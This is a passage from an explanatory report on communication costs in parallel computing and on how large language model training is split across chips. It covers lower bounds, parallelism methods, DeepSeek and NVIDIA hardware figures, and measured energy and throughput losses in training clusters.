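In 2004 Irony, Toledo and Tiskin extended the analysis to P processors that each have a memory of M numbers. They showed that some processor must send or receive at least on the order of n³/(P√M) numbers. This bound falls as memory grows, so it does not rule out eliminating communication by adding enough memory. In *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (2012), Ballard, Demmel and colleagues proved that some processor must communicate at least on the order of n²/P^(2/3) numbers, however much memory each processor has.

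Their proof treats the n³ multiplications as points in a cube. Each processor's share of the work is a set of points that casts a shadow on each of three faces. Two of the shadows mark the entries that the processor needs from the two input matrices, and the third marks the entries of the product that it contributes to. A theorem that Loomis and Whitney published in 1949 limits the number of points to the square root of the product of the three shadows' areas, so a large set must have at least one large shadow. A thousand multiplications involve 300 entries if they form a 10 × 10 × 10 block, but 2,001 if they form a single row.

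If the processors share the work equally, each one's shadows cover at least 3n²/P^(2/3) entries. At the start and finish it holds only its own portion of the three matrices, 3n²/P entries in all, so it must exchange the rest. Adding this up over all the processors gives a total of

3n² × (P^(1/3) − 1).

This is P^(1/3) − 1 times the combined size of the three matrices. It is zero for one processor, equal to the combined size for eight, nine times that size for a thousand and 99 times for a million. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022) shows that a known algorithm attains the bound exactly, and that the bound holds even if every processor has infinite memory.

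This communication matters less for larger matrices, because the arithmetic grows as n³ and the data only as n². With 10,000 rows, each processor does about 370 multiplications for every number it exchanges if there are a thousand processors, and about 34 if there are a million. Doubling the number of rows doubles both figures, which is one reason large problems can be divided among processors more efficiently than small ones.

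### Extra memory in place of communication

Processors with spare memory can store several copies of the matrices between them, so that each processor already holds more of the entries it needs. With c copies, communication per processor can fall by a factor of √c, so four copies can halve it. The benefit ends at about P^(1/3) copies for P processors, or ten copies for a thousand processors, because a lower bound on communication that doesn't depend on memory size then prevents further savings.

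The same tradeoff limits how far a matrix multiplication can scale perfectly, meaning that its running time, including communication, falls in proportion to the number of processors. Ballard and colleagues show that perfect scaling is possible from about n²/M processors, whose memories the matrices just fill, up to about n³/M^(3/2), where n is the width of the matrices and M is the number of entries each processor can store. Processors added within this range provide memory for extra copies of the data. Ignoring constant factors, matrices that fill the memories of 100 processors could scale perfectly to 1,000, and matrices that fill 10,000 could scale to a million. Beyond the range, using eight times as many processors doubles the total amount of data they exchange.

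Demmel and co-authors extended the result to energy in *Perfect strong scaling using no additional energy* (2013). They proved that, within a certain range, adding processors speeds up matrix multiplication, and simulations in which every particle acts on every other, without changing the total energy used. With ten times as many processors, the arithmetic and the total data movement stay the same, and ten times as much memory stays on for a tenth of the time. Communication still uses energy, because the computation is already split among many processors at the start of the range, but adding more within the range doesn't increase that overhead.

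### Distance

If each processor has a fixed size, N of them fill a volume proportional to N, and the distance across that volume grows at least as fast as the cube root of N. Vitányi (1988), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, used this fact to argue against theoretical models that treat communication as free. In one such model, a tree of processors with 2ⁿ branches finds the shortest route through a set of cities by testing every route at once, and the answers need only n steps to reach the root. If n is 150 and each processor occupies a cubic millimetre, the processors fill a sphere with a radius of about 700 million kilometres, and light takes 39 minutes to travel from its centre to its edge.

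Wiring adds a second constraint. In a hypercube network of about a million machines, each machine has 20 links, and a message can reach any other machine in at most 20 hops. Vitányi proved that the average wire in a hypercube must get longer as the network grows, even if wires take up no space and can pass through anything. A three-dimensional grid links each machine only to its neighbours, so its wires stay short at any size, but a message crossing a 100 × 100 × 100 grid can take 297 hops. Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, conclude that once the speed of light and the size of devices are the limits, only layouts that link neighbours can keep growing.

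A signal takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre, so it crosses a 200-metre hall in one microsecond. Most of a ten-microsecond latency inside a building therefore comes from equipment and software, which engineers can improve. Over 1,000 kilometres, the fibre alone adds five milliseconds, during which a GB200 chip at its peak rate could do 12.5 trillion operations.

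Lloyd measures how parallel a computer is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one operation takes. If an operation takes a nanosecond and signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, this ratio is 1 for a machine 30 centimetres across and 1,000 for a machine 300 metres across. Each part of the larger machine can do a thousand operations before a signal arrives from the far side, but any operation that needs data from there has to wait.

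A machine therefore has a best size. Karp and colleagues model a supercomputer as a continuous block of material and add up the times for arithmetic, memory traffic and signals. A larger block spends less time on arithmetic and memory traffic but more on signals. If every result depends on every input, and the amount of memory traffic doesn't change with the machine's size, the total time is shortest when signals take three times as long as everything else together. A job sixteen times as large would take twice as long, even on a machine of the best size for that job. Karp and colleagues conclude that some standard scientific computations are rapidly approaching the limits set by the speed of light. Their model leaves out switches and congestion, so real machines are slower.

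Sending data farther may take more energy as well as more time. *"Information-Friction" and its implications on minimum energy required for communication* (2014) proposes a model in which the energy needed to move information is proportional to the number of bits times the distance. In that model, sending a bit across a machine of the same shape but eight times the volume takes twice the energy, because the machine is twice as wide.

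But distance also slows a single processor with a very large memory, because it must fetch data from the far end. Many processors can each work on the data next to them. Bilardi and Preparata show in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995) that the speedup can therefore exceed the number of processors. The usual limit on speedup assumes that an operation takes the same time wherever its data are. Splitting a computation always adds communication between processors, but it can save more time on memory access than the communication takes.

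### Waiting for the slowest machine

When machines must combine their results, the step ends only after the slowest has finished. Suppose that each of N machines has a random delay with mean d, independent of the others. Suppose too that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a delay is equally likely to end in the next moment however long it has already lasted. With N machines still running, the first one finishes after d/N on average. The next takes a further d/(N − 1), and so on, until the last machine takes a further d alone. The expected longest delay is therefore

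d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

The delay added to each step is about 7.5 times the mean delay on 1,000 machines and 12 times on 100,000. If each step has one second of computation and the mean delay is ten milliseconds, a step takes about 1.075 seconds on 1,000 machines and 1.12 seconds on 100,000.

These figures depend on the exponential assumption. If delays are spread evenly between zero and 2d, the longest cannot exceed 2d. If long delays are more common, so that the chance of exceeding a given length falls only as the inverse square of that length, the expected longest delay is about 28 times the mean for 1,000 machines and 280 times for 100,000. Delays with a shared cause, such as a slow network, cause less waiting because they hold up all the machines together.

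Combining results less often also reduces waiting, because a machine's long and short delays partly cancel out. With exponentially distributed delays, 1,000 machines that combine results after each of 100 steps lose a total of about 750 times the mean delay. If they combine results only once, after all 100 steps, they lose about 135 times the mean delay. A system can also run a second copy of a slow task and use whichever result comes first, but the copy uses energy. Waiting disappears only if every machine takes exactly the same time.

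### Lost correlations

Separate machines that hold correlated data also lose energy in the way Yadav and colleagues describe. Suppose machines A and B each have a copy of the same random bit, and A has to reset its copy to 0. If A can use B's copy, it can flip its own bit whenever B's is 1. This is reversible, because B's copy is enough to restore A's, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply. If A can't use B's copy, it has to erase its own, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

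Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017), in *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, derived the general rule. When one part of a system operates without access to the rest, the least extra energy it loses is

kT ln 2 × (I_before − I_after),

where I is the mutual information between that part and the rest, meaning the number of bits that each reveals about the other. In the example, I falls from one bit to zero. Riechers (2018), in *Transforming Metastable Memories*, also found an unavoidable loss in modular computation beyond the Landauer limit, and worked out the thermodynamic costs of every logic gate with two inputs and one output.

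Boyd and colleagues show that a device which reads a sequence of symbols can be designed to avoid this loss if its memory keeps the information that links one symbol to the next. But machines A and B would have to send a message to use the correlation, and with present hardware the message would take far more energy than it saved. The loss is only the Landauer limit for each bit of lost correlation, billions of times less than present chips use per operation. In practice it is the least important of these costs, and it also occurs in a single computer made of separate logic gates.

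### Nearly independent tasks

"Embarrassingly parallel" jobs have almost no overhead. Suppose a thousand machines each run one independent simulation for an hour. If one machine sends the other 999 their starting values and collects their results, that takes 1,998 messages. If each message takes ten microseconds, sending them one after another takes 20 milliseconds, or about six millionths of the hour.

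Waiting adds more overhead. If the thousand simulations have exponential delays with a mean of one minute, the last finishes about seven and a half minutes late, and by then the average machine has been idle for six and a half. With 100,000 simulations to run, a machine that finishes early can start another, so idle time occurs only near the end of about a hundred hours of work. The overhead would be exactly zero only if nobody combined the results, but then the machines would be running a thousand separate computations instead of one.

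The overhead is never zero, but it can be too small to matter. Its share of the running time depends mainly on how much work each machine does between messages. The simulations run for an hour between messages. When 64 processors sum a million numbers, each does only 16 microseconds of arithmetic, so messages take up almost four-fifths of the running time.

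## How is the training of a large model divided among chips?

Large models have to be divided because they don't fit on one chip. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 12.9 terabytes of memory during training. The parameters account for only 0.8 terabytes. The gradients take 1.6, and the optimiser state, a running record used in calculating how far to move each parameter, takes 4.9. The other 5.6 terabytes hold activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training this model requires more than 160 of them.

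Developers divide training by examples (data parallelism), within weight matrices, by layers or by experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only ways to do it. Chips can split a single matrix multiplication only along the batch or the dimensions of the weights. Otherwise they must do different multiplications, which belong to different layers or different experts. Context parallelism, another common method, divides a long text among several chips. On this view, it is data parallelism with extra communication for attention.

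### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies exchange nothing during the forward pass. Once per update they combine their gradients in an all-reduce, which for P parameters and N copies moves at least

2P(N − 1)

numbers in total. The number of tokens doesn't appear in this formula, so the exchange takes just as long when each copy has little work to do.

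Suppose 64 chips share each copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s and has a 50 GB/s link. In 16-bit format the gradients take up 140 GB, or about 2.2 GB per chip. To combine its gradients with those from the other copies, each chip receives about twice that amount, which takes 0.09 seconds. If each copy processes 65,536 tokens per update, the arithmetic takes 1.1 seconds, so the exchange adds only about 8 percent.

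With 64 copies, this arrangement uses 4,096 chips and a batch of 4.2 million tokens. If the developer uses 512 copies for the same batch, each copy gets 8,192 tokens. The arithmetic then takes 0.13 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.09 seconds, so eight times as many chips finish an update only about five times as fast.

Chips can do some of the exchange while they compute. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layer first, so the chips can send those while they work on earlier layers. With 65,536 tokens per copy, the backward pass lasts about 0.7 seconds, which leaves plenty of time for the exchange. With 8,192 tokens, it lasts 0.09 seconds, about as long as the exchange itself.

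Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every copy of the model stores the same parameters, gradients and optimiser state. A method called ZeRO divides this duplicated data among the chips. Foreman (2026) gives the savings in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory. Without ZeRO, a model with a billion parameters in 32-bit format needs 16 gigabytes per chip, excluding activations. Dividing the optimiser state among 64 chips reduces this to 8.1 gigabytes, dividing the gradients too reduces it to 4.2, and dividing the parameters as well reduces it to 0.25.

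Dividing the optimiser state adds almost no traffic. The chips stop halfway through the all-reduce, when each has the finished sum for one segment of the gradients. Each chip updates the parameters in its segment, and the chips then distribute the new parameters instead of the gradients. Dividing the parameters adds more traffic, because the chips have to collect each layer's parameters from one another shortly before they use them.

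### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer as two matrices. The first turns the d_model numbers that represent a token into a longer list of d_ff numbers, and the second turns that list back into d_model numbers. Each chip holds the part of the first matrix that produces its share of the longer list, and the part of the second matrix that uses that share. Each chip then computes a partial sum of the layer's output for every token, and the chips have to add these partial sums before the next layer can start.

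This takes one all-reduce per layer in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. For L layers, b tokens and N chips, the total is

4Lb × d_model × (N − 1)

numbers per update. A smaller batch reduces this traffic and the arithmetic equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them. Wider layers do, because the arithmetic grows with d_ff and the traffic doesn't.

Suppose the model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and a d_model of 8,192. The 64 chips of each copy form eight groups, each with ten layers, and the eight chips in a group split each matrix among them. For 65,536 tokens, each chip receives about 38 gigabytes. This takes 0.75 seconds at 50 GB/s, compared with 1.1 seconds of arithmetic. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between chips in the same server, carries 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100 and would take 0.08 seconds. Models that compute attention as a separate step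 need about twice as many exchanges. The next step has to wait for each sum, so the exchanges are hard to overlap with arithmetic, and developers keep tensor parallelism on their fastest links.

With many chips, it is better to cut each matrix along both dimensions, so that every chip holds a roughly square block. The total traffic is then about

8Lb × √(d_model × d_ff × N),

which grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If d_ff is four times d_model, 64 chips that hold such blocks send about 43% as much data as 64 chips that hold strips.

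### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Each chip or group of chips holds a stage, which is usually a block of consecutive layers. It passes its results for each token to the next stage, and in the backward pass it sends gradients the other way. With N stages, the total is

2b × d_model × (N − 1)

numbers per update. In the example above, each boundary between stages carries about 1.1 gigabytes in each direction for one copy of the model, which is little compared with the traffic for tensor parallelism.

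The main cost is waiting. If the whole batch went through the stages together, only one stage would work at a time, and each of 16 stages would be idle for 94% of the time. The training program therefore cuts the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the stages. The last stage waits N − 1 steps for the first microbatch and then has m steps of work, and the backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. The idle fraction is

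(N − 1)/(N − 1 + m).

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, the chips are idle 19% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take 1,485 microbatches. But a chip has to read its weights from memory for every microbatch, so very small microbatches leave it waiting for memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in 8-bit arithmetic, square matrices must have about 896 rows and columns to keep an H100 busy. If a copy of the model processes 65,536 tokens in 64 microbatches, each microbatch has 1,024 tokens. If it processes only 8,192 tokens, each has 128, and the chip can't exceed about 43% of its peak rate.

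Interleaving reduces the idle time without shrinking the microbatches. Each chip holds several separate groups of layers instead of one block. In a 64-layer model with 16 stages, the first chip might hold layers 1, 17, 33 and 49, so every microbatch passes through it four times. With i groups per chip, the idle fraction falls to (N − 1)/(N − 1 + im), or about 5.5% in this case. But each token then crosses 63 boundaries instead of 15, so the traffic roughly quadruples.

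A schedule from 2024 called ZB-H2 removes the idle time completely. In the backward pass, the previous stage needs only the gradients of the activations to proceed. The gradients of the weights aren't needed until the end of the update, so the chip can compute them when it would otherwise be idle. ZB-H2 needs at least 2N − 1 microbatches, or 31 for 16 stages, and about twice as much memory as interleaving. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible in large clusters, where memory is abundant. Memory isn't abundant everywhere, however, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes recomputing most of the values passed between layers to save it.

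### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism divides a mixture-of-experts model, such as Beam, by giving each chip some of the experts, which are the model's specialised sub-networks. In every layer, a small network called the router chooses experts for each token. The numbers representing the token are sent to the chips that hold those experts, which process them and send back the results. Any chip may have to send data to any other, so engineers call this exchange an all-to-all.

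Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse the simplest case, in which each token uses one expert per layer and then moves straight to its expert in the next layer. The total for N groups of experts is

2b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N − 1)/N

numbers per update. The last factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the traffic soon stops rising. Sending each token to eight experts and returning the results takes about 16 times as much. Spreading the experts over more chips also sends more of the traffic between servers, where bandwidth is five to ten times lower than on NVLink, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*.

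Whether the chips can hide this traffic depends on the width of the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that the larger model in its series does 6,144 FLOP in its experts for every byte it sends, so a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need a link of 65 GB/s. The same formula gives 98 GB/s for the smaller model, whose experts are two-thirds as wide. The number of experts per token does not affect these figures, because each extra expert adds arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion.

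Tensor parallelism works poorly for experts because their matrices are already small, and splitting them makes the arithmetic less efficient. Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole, but some experts may receive more tokens than others, and then the other chips have to wait for the ones with the busiest experts. Developers therefore adjust the router during training to even out the load.

### Why developers combine the methods

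The table compares the traffic when each method alone divides the example model eight ways, with a batch of 4.2 million tokens and 16-bit numbers. The row for experts assumes a mixture-of-experts model with the same d_model and number of layers.

| Method | Numbers sent per update | Data sent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 2b × d_model × (N − 1) | 1.0 terabyte |
| Data | 2P(N − 1) | 2.0 terabytes |
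| Expert (one per token) | 2b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N − 1)/N | 9.5 terabytes |
| Tensor (strips) | 4Lb × d_model × (N − 1) | 154 terabytes |

Combining methods reduces traffic because the total number of chips is the product of the numbers used in each method, while the total traffic is the sum of each method's traffic. If each chip could hold the whole model, data parallelism alone on 4,096 chips would send about 1,150 terabytes per update. Combining eight-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and 64 copies of the model also uses 4,096 chips but sends about 173 terabytes. Tensor parallelism accounts for 154 of those terabytes, all of which can stay on the fast links inside servers.

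Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the division that minimises total traffic for a very large cluster. The numbers of model copies and stages should each grow as the fourth root of the number of chips, and the number of chips that share each matrix should grow as the square root. A cluster 16 times as large would have twice as many copies and stages, and four times as many chips per matrix. They acknowledge that memory, latency and idle time change the exact figures. They also treat every link alike, whereas tensor parallelism in practice rarely extends beyond chips connected by fast links.

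Foreman advises developers to start with data parallelism and add other methods only when memory limits require it. It recommends adding ZeRO first, then tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

Different parts of the same layer can also be divided among chips in different ways. Attention has large matrices and no experts, so it benefits from tensor parallelism, while the experts should stay whole. In an example from NVIDIA's report, 256 chips are arranged in four pipeline stages of 64. Older software required the same layout for both parts, so it could spread the experts over at most eight chips. Separate layouts let the experts use all 64 chips in each stage, while attention keeps its four-way tensor parallelism.

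### A model designed around slow links

DeepSeek designed its V3 model around the limits of its hardware. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's own account, the H800 has an NVLink bandwidth of 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. The H800's bandwidth is split into 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable. Each chip's link to other servers carries 50 GB/s.

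DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient on the slower NVLink. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. It also divided the optimiser state among the data-parallel copies.

Each token in V3 goes to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses. If the eight experts are in eight different servers, the token has to cross the slow network eight times. If several are in the same server, it can cross once and reach the others over NVLink. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts in at most four servers per token. Random routing would spread the eight experts over 5.3 servers on average, so the rule cuts slow traffic by at least about a quarter compared with random routing. The drawback is that the network's layout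 restricts which experts a token can use.

Even so, communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which feeds microbatches from both ends of the pipeline and does the arithmetic for one microbatch during the transfers for another. It needs two copies of the parameters, but the extra memory is modest because each chip holds only a few experts. Managing the transfers also occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, and those units could not do the model's arithmetic in the meantime.

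The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek dropped the limit on servers per token. Its software now divides the experts on each chip into small groups, or waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends out the results of the previous one. In tests of running models, not training them, this was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as doing the steps separately. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that keeping arithmetic, memory and network busy at once can push a chip to its power limit and force it to slow down.

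### From servers to racks

Newer systems extend the fast links from the eight chips in a server to all the chips in a rack. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, NVLink connects 72 chips. The table gives the bandwidth per chip in each direction, which for NVLink is half the figure NVIDIA advertises. The rack figures come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

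| System | Chips on fast links | Bandwidth on fast links (GB/s) | Bandwidth beyond them (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 | 100 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,800 | 200 |

A chip's own memory is faster than any of these links, delivering about 8,000 GB/s on the GB300 and 22,000 GB/s on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 system. On the GB300, a chip's memory is about nine times faster than the links between chips in a rack, which are about nine times faster than the links between racks.

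A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of the chips' own fast memory, according to NVIDIA, which is enough for the 12.9 terabytes that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model needs. The same model would need 21 servers of H100s. The 64 chips that held one set of V3's experts would also fit in a single Vera Rubin rack, so tokens would never have to leave the rack to reach an expert. The rack's switches can also do some of the addition in an all-reduce.

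But arithmetic speed is growing faster than the bandwidth of the links. From the GB300 to Vera Rubin, the bandwidth inside and between racks doubled, while the peak rate for training in 4-bit arithmetic rose 3.5-fold. NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips imply a peak of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip in 8-bit arithmetic. At 6,144 FLOP per byte transferred, the links inside a rack would let experts run at about 63% of that rate, and the links between racks at about 7%. These percentages somewhat understate how much of the peak a chip can use, because it can also do the arithmetic for attention during the transfers, but the gap between them is large enough to make keeping experts within one rack worthwhile.

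Larger runs still have to use the slower links between racks. According to notes by the researcher Lockwood, NVIDIA's standard block above the rack joins eight racks, or 576 chips. The 100-megawatt site would have about 555 racks, and in a run that used all of them, the chips would have to exchange gradients over the slower links at every update, at a ninth of the bandwidth available inside a rack.

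## How much time and energy do real clusters lose?

Training clusters lose time and energy when they move data and when chips wait for one another. They also lose time when machines break down. The energy needed to move data depends mostly on how far it goes, and sending one bit across a building can take hundreds of times as much energy as an arithmetic operation.

### Energy per bit

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips and a power supply of 150 megawatts. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts. At that power and its peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, a chip uses about 0.48 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per FLOP.

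In *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, drew attention to how much energy it takes to move data. On the circuits he described, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 pJ, while fetching 64 bits from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 40 pJ per bit. AI chips now have stacks of memory right beside them, and the current type takes 3.44 pJ per bit, according to *RPU* (2026), a paper on a proposed chip for running language models. But arithmetic now takes less energy too, so fetching one 16-bit number from this memory still takes as much energy as about 115 FLOP.

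Sending a bit over a longer wire takes more energy because the wire acts as a capacitor that has to be charged, as *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) explains. *RPU* gives a figure of 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre inside a memory chip. For links between chips in the same package, an industry standard sets targets of 0.25 to 0.5 pJ per bit, according to *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026). Longer links need stronger signals and more complex circuits. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) assumes 5 pJ per bit for a long electrical link and 13 pJ per bit for a conventional optical one.

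| Path | Energy per bit (pJ) | FLOP that use as much energy as moving one 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One millimetre inside a memory chip | 0.2 | 7 |
| Between chips in one package | 0.25–0.5 | 8–17 |
| From the memory beside the chip | 3.4 | 115 |
| Long electrical link | 5 | 170 |
| Conventional optical link | 13 | 430 |
| Through the switches inside a rack | 36 | 1,200 |
| Through the switches between racks | 190 | 6,400 |

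The last two rows are estimates from Meta's power plan, which budgets about 261 watts per chip for the switches inside racks and 154 watts for the switches between them. Dividing these by the chip's bandwidth, 900 GB/s inside the rack and 100 GB/s outside it, gives the energy per bit. The real figures are higher because the estimates assume that the links are always busy and leave out network cards and optical modules.

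DeepSeek's larger V4 model, a mixture of experts, does 6,144 FLOP in its experts for every byte it sends. At 0.48 pJ per FLOP, that computation takes about 2,900 pJ. Switches use about 290 pJ to send the byte within a rack and about 1,500 pJ to send it across the building, so keeping experts within a rack saves energy as well as time.

### Optical links built into switches

Copper wires can carry very fast signals only a few metres, so links between distant racks use light. In the conventional design, an electrical link carries data from the chip to a pluggable module at the edge of the equipment, which converts it to light. The electrical link uses 5 pJ per bit and the module uses 8, for a total of 13. For a chip with 7.2 terabits per second of bandwidth inside its rack, optical links would use about 94 watts, compared with 36 watts for electrical ones.

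Manufacturers have started putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, a design called co-packaged optics. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) gives about 6.7 pJ per bit for the optical parts of NVIDIA's and Broadcom's versions. This is not much less than the 8 pJ of a pluggable module. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* estimates a total of 12 pJ for a co-packaged link, including 5 pJ for the electrical link that it assumes the switch chip still needs to reach the optics.

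Larger savings depend on shortening that electrical link. The same paper estimates that a design called Passage, in which the processor sits directly on top of a layer that carries light, would use 4.3 pJ per bit. The estimate comes from component figures, not from measurements of a working cluster. Laboratory devices use less energy, with one reaching 0.9 pJ per bit, but their figures cover only the optical part.

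### The network's share of power

Meta's switches between racks use 8 to 9% of the site's power, up from 6% in an earlier design with H100 chips. The share rose partly because Meta gave each GB200 chip 100 GB/s of bandwidth to other racks, twice as much as in NVIDIA's reference design.

The switches inside the racks use more power than those between racks. They account for 9.4 of the 52.8 kilowatts that Meta budgets for the components of a 36-chip rack, or about 18%. Together, the two sets of switches take about a quarter of the power that goes to the racks and the network between them. Network cards, optical modules and some smaller parts, whose individual figures Meta keeps confidential, take at most another 8% of rack power.

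### Throughput and power as a cluster grows

The most detailed public measurements of how these losses change with scale come from Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hardware Scaling and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Training of Language Models*. They trained Llama-2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100 chips, with eight chips per server, and averaged each measurement over 50 training steps.

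In the main experiment, each chip had the same amount of work, two passages of 4,096 tokens per step, however many chips were used. This is Gustafson's case, in which the problem grows with the machine. The model had 7 billion parameters, and the chips used a form of ZeRO to save memory. Up to 128 chips, most of the communication happened during computation, so it added little time. Beyond that, the chips had to wait for data from each other.

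The waiting grew because the chips collect each layer's parameters in a ring, and a larger ring has more steps while the arithmetic on each chip stays the same. When the number of chips rose from 128 to 2,048, throughput per chip fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many chips did only about ten times as much work in the same time.

Average power per chip fell only slightly, from 658 watts in the smaller cluster to 620 watts in the larger one. As a result, each token took about 50% more energy in the larger cluster.

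Much of this loss was avoidable. With tensor parallelism added, the 2,048 chips processed 53% more tokens per second and drew only 30 watts more per chip. Tensor parallelism requires more exchanges between chips, but it reduces the number of chips in each ring. The table combines these results.

| Chips and method | Throughput per chip (128 chips = 100) | Power per chip (watts) | Tokens per joule (128 chips = 100) |
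|---|---|---|---|
| 128, data parallelism | 100 | 658 | 100 |
| 2,048, data parallelism | 63 | 620 | 67 |
| 2,048, data and tensor parallelism | 96 | about 650 | 97 |

Fernandez and colleagues had less success when they kept the batch the same size and added chips to finish it sooner, which is Amdahl's case. With a batch of 32 passages, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 chips to less than 15% on 256, even with the best way they could find to divide the work for each number of chips. Sixteen times as many chips therefore trained the model less than six times as fast. On 512 to 2,048 chips, models with 7 and 70 billion parameters lost more than 30% of their utilisation when the batch size stayed fixed.

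Larger models didn't remove the problem, because they have more parameters and gradients to exchange as well as more arithmetic to do. Longer passages of text did help, since they add arithmetic without adding parameters to exchange. But developers can't lengthen the passages freely, because that changes how the model learns.

Faster chips lowered utilisation. With the work divided in the best way for each type of chip, utilisation was 60% on the A100 and 41% on the newer H100. The H100's peak rate is 3.2 times as high, but its links to other chips in the server are only 1.5 times as fast. Each H100 did useful arithmetic about 2.2 times as fast as an A100.

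### Why waiting chips draw power

If a chip in the 128-chip cluster drew 658 watts while it worked, each chip in the larger cluster must have drawn about 560 watts during the extra waiting to average 620. A chip still draws power while it waits for data because its processing units run the programs that send and receive data, and these programs keep checking whether the next piece has arrived. Its memory and clock also stay on, and current leaks through its transistors.

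Some energy models use a much lower power figure for chips that are communicating. In *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing*, Seal, Alam and colleagues (2025) count 560 watts for a busy chip and 90 watts for a communicating one, based on the Frontier supercomputer. With that ratio, average power in the larger H100 cluster would have fallen by about 31% instead of 6%. The power a chip draws while waiting probably depends on the software and on how long each wait lasts.

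Seal and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the waiting. A small extra layer on each chip compresses the data that tensor parallelism would send in full, and the receiving chips expand it. On up to 256 chips, this method used about half as much energy as tensor parallelism to reach the same training error. They tested only simple networks without attention, and they warn against assuming that large language models would save as much.

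### Heat and uneven chips

Chips of the same type run at different speeds because some get hotter than others. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, on clusters of 64 H100s, 32 H200s and 32 AMD processors. In the NVIDIA servers, air flows from front to back, so the chips at the back get air that the others have already warmed, and their temperatures were up to 27% higher. Hot chips throttle, or lower their clock speed to avoid damage, and the rest of the cluster has to wait for them. In one incident, a power fault in one server made its chips run more than four times slower and held up the whole job.

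How developers divide the model affects how hot the chips get. Pipelines with many stages kept the chips busier and reduced communication, but raised peak power and temperature. With tensor parallelism, the chips drew less power but spent more time communicating. For a model with 175 billion parameters, 16 pipeline stages with two-way tensor parallelism gave a better balance than 32 stages without it.

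Overlapping communication with arithmetic also made chips hotter. The overlap usually helped when there was a lot of tensor parallelism, because it hid long transfers, but it slowed training in some deep pipelines, largely because the chips throttled.

Extra arithmetic can save energy. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x22B, recomputing activations instead of storing them freed enough memory for each server to hold a complete set of experts. Tokens no longer had to leave the server to reach an expert, and training became more than twice as efficient as with the best way of dividing the work across processors without recomputation.

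Go and colleagues also tried giving more work to the cooler chips. In an 80-layer model, they put 21 layers on each cool stage and 19 on each hot one, which improved efficiency by 4% and narrowed the temperature gap by 8%. In a larger model with more stages, the only practical split was 13 and 11 layers. This narrowed the gap by 17% but made training 7% less efficient, presumably because the other stages had to wait for those with 13 layers.

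The servers in these tests had links of only 100 gigabits per second, whereas each chip at Meta's site has 800. So communication mattered more in these tests than it would in a leading AI company's cluster.

### Running chips below full power

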